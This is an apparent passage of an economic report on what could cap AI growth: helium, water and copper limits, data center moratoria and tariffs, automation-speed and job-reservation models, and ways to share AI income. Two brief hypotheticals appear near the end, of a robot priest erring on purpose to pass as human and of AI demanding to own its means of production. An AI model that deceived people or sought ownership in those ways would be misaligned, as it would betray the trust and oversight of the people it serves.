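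One likely reason is that chipmakers can outbid almost anyone. If the world uses helium in the same proportions as the United States, at most 17 percent goes to chips, and that helium would cost about $390 million at the 2025 price. At ten times the price, it would cost only 0.6 percent of forecast DRAM sales. Lifting gas, welding and diving account for another 30 percent of US helium use, about the same as the share of world supply that was lost. All three can partly switch to other gases. Hospitals are in a worse position, because MRI scanners use 15 percent of US helium and most can't run without it.

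Helium is the closest of these materials to a fixed factor, since the Earth produces it over millions of years and it escapes into space after use. But known and estimated resources would last about 200 years at the current rate, and chip factories can recycle more of what they use. Supply is tighter in the short run. Even before the war, USGS expected world production capacity to stay about the same through 2029.

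### How data centers get rid of heat

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Fans or a liquid loop carry the heat away from the chip, and the building must then release it outdoors. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water, which takes little electricity. A dry cooler works like a car radiator and uses almost no water, but it needs more fan power and may also need a refrigeration unit on hot days. Liquid cooling makes dry coolers easier to use, because the liquid can be warm enough when it leaves the chips for summer air to cool it.

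Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes

$$\frac{3.6\ \text{MJ}}{2.4\ \text{MJ per liter}} = 1.5\ \text{liters}$$

An H100 and its share of the data center use 1.4 kilowatts, or 34 kilowatt-hours a day. Removing all the resulting heat by evaporation would take 50 liters of water a day, the same amount that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow each person in their decent standard of living. Producing a person's food takes far more, around 3,000 liters a day, though much of that is rain that falls on fields.

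Avoiding fresh water costs little. If dry cooling raises electricity use by 10 percent, it adds about a cent an hour to the cost of running an H100. Generating that extra electricity can evaporate water at the power plant, but usually much less than a cooling tower would have used. Desalinated seawater costs roughly a dollar per cubic meter, so 50 liters a day would cost 5 cents, compared with $66 a day to rent the chip.

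### Water use and local shortages

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that US data centers directly used 66 billion liters of water for cooling in 2023. That is about 0.1 percent of the 54 trillion liters that US public water systems withdraw each year, and 0.04 percent of the roughly 160 trillion liters that farms withdraw for irrigation. These percentages slightly understate data centers' share of water consumption, because some of the water that farms and cities withdraw flows back to rivers, while evaporated water is lost to the area.

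Even a huge expansion of AI would use little of the world's water. If AI drew a terawatt around the clock, almost a third of current world electricity use, and evaporated water to remove all the heat, it would need about 13 cubic kilometers of water a year, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometers people withdraw annually.

Local effects can still be serious. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developers continued outside the city limits with an air-cooled design. In 2024, Google gave up its original plan for a data center in Santiago, Chile, after a court ordered a new review of its effect on the local water supply. Google said any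 new plan would use air cooling.

These disputes stopped particular designs in particular places, but apart from the delay, they didn't reduce how much computing companies could build. In a dry town, water scarcity instead endangers people, because a data center can pay a hundred times what a farmer can for the same water.

### Could any of these cap the number of AI workers?

Copper is the only mineral that could plausibly limit the total amount of work AI can do, and it wouldn't do so soon. If a tenth of today's copper reserves went into data centers at 27 tonnes per megawatt, those data centers could draw 3.6 terawatts. That would run 2.6 billion AI workers nonstop at 1.4 kilowatts each, matching the working hours of about 11 billion people. The power plants and lines to supply them would need copper too, but AI could do three times as much work as today's human workforce before copper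 ran short.

| Input | Likely effect of a shortage on AI | People's needs that compete for it |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Delays construction, and could limit growth after several years of yearly doubling | Housing, power grids |
| Gallium and germanium | Raises the price of some parts and moves refining to new countries | Internet connections |
| Rare earths | Delays robots, mostly outside China | Electric cars, wind power |
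| Helium | Little so far, but a longer cutoff could delay chips | MRI scans |
| Water | Moves data centers or changes how they cool | Drinking water, food |

Gallium is fairly close to being the AI-specific limit that Noah Smith's argument depends on, but AI companies use so little of it that they could pay almost any price. Copper and water fit Barnett's argument better, because AI companies could outbid most people for them. For now, though, data centers use about 2 percent of the world's copper and far less than 1 percent of its water, too little to make either much scarcer for everyone else.

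## Limits set by law and who owns the scarce resources

None of the natural shortages looks likely to hold AI back for good, but a government could create a lasting one on purpose. In his 2026 introduction on Noahpinion, Noah Smith writes that readers can take his post as a case for limiting data centers, so that AI never uses too much of the energy and land people need. He does not go as far as the "hard cap" he attributes to Senator Bernie Sanders.

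### What is in force

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate in March. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products, prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public, among other conditions. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), it is unlikely to advance. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January.

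The bill doesn't define "upgrading." If the term includes replacing old chips, American AI compute would shrink every year as chips wore out. Otherwise, compute could keep growing inside the same buildings.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Freezes AI data center construction nationwide | Introduced, not passed |
| New York executive order | Pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | In force since July 14 |
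| Maine bill | Would have paused permits above 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| Ohio constitutional amendment | Would ban data centers above 25 megawatts | Too few signatures for the 2026 ballot |
| AEP Ohio electricity tariff | Makes new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for | In force since 2025 |
| Dominion tariff in Virginia | Sets similar minimum payments for 14 years | Starts in January 2027 |
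| Minnesota data center fee | Charges the largest data centers $2 to $5 million a year | Law since 2025 |

New York's pause doesn't cover local permits, projects whose state applications were already complete, or facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. The legislature had approved a broader moratorium in June. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor in December.

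Most legal limits on data centers are local. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose restrictions in 40 (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*), though some of these votes were only advisory. Fourteen state legislatures had considered restrictions by July, but only New York had a statewide moratorium (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).

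The tariffs have the narrower purpose of keeping a utility's other customers from paying for lines and power plants that a data center requested but never used. After regulators approved Ohio's tariff, developers cut their requests to AEP from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the projects were speculative. New York may follow, since the governor has ordered regulators to study the effects of large data centers on the grid (Thompson Hine, *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*). Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, wants the regulators to create a separate rate for these data centers.

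Governments have barely begun to tax AI's energy use. Minnesota's fee comes closest to such a tax, but even $5 million a year from a 100-megawatt data center running at full load is only about 0.6 cents a kilowatt-hour, which would add less than a cent to the $2.74 hourly rent on an H100. Many states still exempt data centers from sales tax. New York's governor plans to seek repeal of her state's exemptions for the largest data centers, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

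In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue. The tax would raise $30 billion on revenue of $1 trillion a year, or about $90 per American. It would make AI about 3 percent more expensive at most, so any benefit to workers would come almost entirely from how the government spent the money.

### How a cap would affect wages

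Smith's doctor earns $2 an hour when a unit of compute costs $10, and $100 when it costs $500. If a legal cap on the amount of compute keeps the price at $500 instead of $10, her pay is fifty times as high, but so is the price of an AI appointment. She therefore gains only when she buys things that take little AI to produce, such as land.

The owner of a unit of compute gains $490 an hour from the same cap. A moratorium gives that windfall to companies that already have data centers. A government that auctioned a limited number of permits to run AI could collect much of the windfall for the public.

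In Restrepo's model, a cap on compute can lower wages. If compute in the bread-and-wine economy stopped at 100 units, each unit would earn 0.5 a day instead of 0.25, so replacing a winemaker would cost 2 a day instead of 1. But the winemaker would earn only 0.5, half the long-run wage, because there would be too little bread to go with the wine. Expensive compute raises the most a worker can charge before AI becomes cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay that much.

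Capping the growth of capital and labor raises wages in Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed factor. The next table uses their formula to compare a cap at tenfold growth with growth that reaches a thousandfold.

| Effect of the cap | Fixed factor gets 10% of income | Fixed factor gets 30% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1.6 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Land that a day's wage rents | 100 times as much | 100 times as much |
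| Output | 98% lower | 96% lower |

This cap stops factories as well as chips, so a cap on AI alone would probably cost less. But the largest benefit by far is access to land and energy, which Smith now emphasizes, and a government could secure that more cheaply by reserving some of each for people. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a decent life requires 485 watts per person, about a third of what the United States generates per resident. If the law reserved that much for people, AI could use all the growth in supply.

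### If AI moves elsewhere

AI can be used remotely, so an employer in New York can use a data center in Virginia. Industry groups similarly warned that Maine's bill would push projects to neighboring states (JURIST, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026)). New York's pause also affects a small market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*).

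A national freeze would leak too. If a country with a share s of the world's AI compute stops adding any, and compute elsewhere keeps growing g-fold a year, the freeze delays the growth of the world's total by at most

$$\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{1}{1-s}\right)}{\ln g}$$

years. At 2.5-fold growth, a permanent freeze in a country with half of the world's compute buys nine months. With three quarters of it, the freeze buys a year and a half. Both figures assume that none of the chips the country would have bought go abroad instead. If they all do, there is no delay.

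Sanders's bill is meant to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws. The ban could have a large effect because American companies design most AI chips. But China is building its own, and the bill doesn't stop American employers from buying AI work from data centers abroad. Workers would also have to compete with goods that foreign firms make using AI.

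A local limit protects local resources better than it protects wages. If Tucson turns away a data center that would evaporate its water, the city keeps that water even if the data center is built elsewhere. Voters who mainly want to protect their wells and power bills may therefore get what they voted for, even if their wages don't change.

### Slowing automation instead of compute

Korinek and Suh consider a policy that limits which tasks machines may do, but not how many machines there are. They ask how fast a government should let automation proceed if it cares only about wage growth. If machines take over a fraction λ of the remaining human-only tasks each year, their model implies that wages eventually grow at

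$$g_w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda}{1-\sigma} & \text{if } \lambda \le (1-\sigma)g \\[2ex] \dfrac{g-\lambda}{\sigma} & \text{if } (1-\sigma)g < \lambda < g \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } \lambda \ge g \end{cases}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and g is how fast the economy would grow with full automation, 18 percent a year in their simulations. With σ at 0.5, this gives:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
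|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None, after a collapse |

Investors run out of useful things for machines to do when automation is too slow. If it moves too fast, people lose tasks before there are enough machines to make the remaining human work valuable.

In one simulation of AGI arriving over 20 years, the government doesn't interfere for the first 14 years. It then slows automation, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

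The 18 percent figure is hard to take literally because it requires each machine to keep producing output worth half its cost every year, however many machines there are. With a fixed factor in the model, none of these speeds would keep labor scarce forever, and only a permanent exception for some tasks could do so.

### Jobs reserved for people

Society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs," a term from earlier work by Korinek and Juelfs. In their model, people stay scarce as long as the reserved share of tasks is larger than people's share of the combined workforce of people and machines. With nine machines per person, more than 10 percent of tasks must be reserved, but with 999 the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

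The next table applies their formula with σ at 0.5 and a fixed number of machines. It gives wages as a multiple of what people would earn if machines could do everything.

| Tasks reserved for people | Wage with 9 machines per person | Output lost | Wage with 999 machines per person | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | None | 86 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 10% | 24 | 97.5% |

The large gain to workers from reserving 1 percent of tasks in a highly automated economy depends on the formula's assumption that the economy can hardly do without any task, reserved or not. If trials became 86 times as expensive, many people would settle out of court, and judges would earn much less than the table shows.

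The exceptions may also be hard to maintain. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges were shown to be fairer than human ones, leaving decisions to error-prone people could become untenable. A robot priest might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

Paying people directly would cost less than reserving tasks for them. With nine machines per person and a fifth of tasks reserved, output falls from 10 units to 9 while wages rise from 1 to 3.2. If machines were allowed to do every task and their owners gave workers the extra 2.2 units, workers would be as well off and owners would have one unit more. Workers might still prefer the jobs, because an employer who needs them has a reason to keep paying.

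### Who receives the income

Restrepo reassured readers that total income from everything except compute still rises, even if wages fall. A numerical example shows how much a person's income then depends on what they own.

Suppose income averages $50,000 per person, of which $30,000 is wages, $15,000 goes to the owners of machines and $5,000 goes to landowners. Capital and labor then grow a thousandfold while the amount of land stays the same. In Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage falls to $15,000 and land rent rises to $2.5 million per person. Wages and rent together are 72 times as high as before, but a person who owns no land and lives on wages loses half their income.

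Someone who owned 0.6 percent of an average share of the land would break even, measured in machine-made goods. Housing is different because the rent on the land under a home would also be 501 times as high. Homeowners could stay where they are, but about a third of American households rent.

Smith raises a more basic worry that AI might one day demand to own its means of production. People would then no longer receive any of the income from AI.

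### Ways to share it

A resource dividend would give everyone a small stake in scarce resources. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A government could do the same with revenue from land, minerals or permits to run AI. The payments would rise as those resources became more valuable, which is when wages would be under the most pressure. The strongest objection is that politicians can cut the dividend. Alaska's governor halved it in 2016 when oil revenue fell, and the legislature has argued over its size ever since. People who depended on a dividend for food would have much more to lose than Alaskans did, and if nobody needed their labor, they couldn't fight a cut by threatening to strike.

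Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, much like land. Public ownership makes the most sense in his model, where nearly all income eventually goes to compute and a dividend from land would capture little of it. But compute, unlike land, wears out. Suppose a public fund bought 10 percent of the world's AI compute and never reinvested. If each year its chips lost 30 percent of their capacity and the world's total grew 2.5-fold, its share would fall to 0.2 percent after three years. To keep its share, the public would have to spend enormous sums every year and bear the losses if demand fell short. Seizing private chips would avoid the purchase price once, but few investors would then pay for the next generation.

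A tax on land rents has the strongest theoretical case, because it can't reduce the amount of land and landowners can't move land abroad. By contrast, in Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed factor such as land, a 20 percent tax on machine income raises the long-run wage by 25 percent, because investors build fewer machines until the return makes up for the tax. But output falls by 87 percent if the fixed factor receives 10 percent of income, or by 41 percent if it receives 30 percent. With the 10 percent share, a tax of about 24 percent on the fixed factor's rent would raise as much money without reducing output, but it would not raise the wage.

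Rent is hard to tell apart from the return on investment, especially for energy. Sunlight is free, but somebody has to build the solar panels. When electricity is scarce, high profits help persuade investors to build more power plants, so a badly designed tax on those profits would prolong the shortage. Britain ran into this problem with its 2023 levy on electricity generators' windfall revenue, and it exempted new projects later that year. Land is easier to tax, but the price of a site falls as soon as buyers expect the tax. Whoever owned the site at that moment would bear the whole loss, including retired people whose savings are mostly in their homes.
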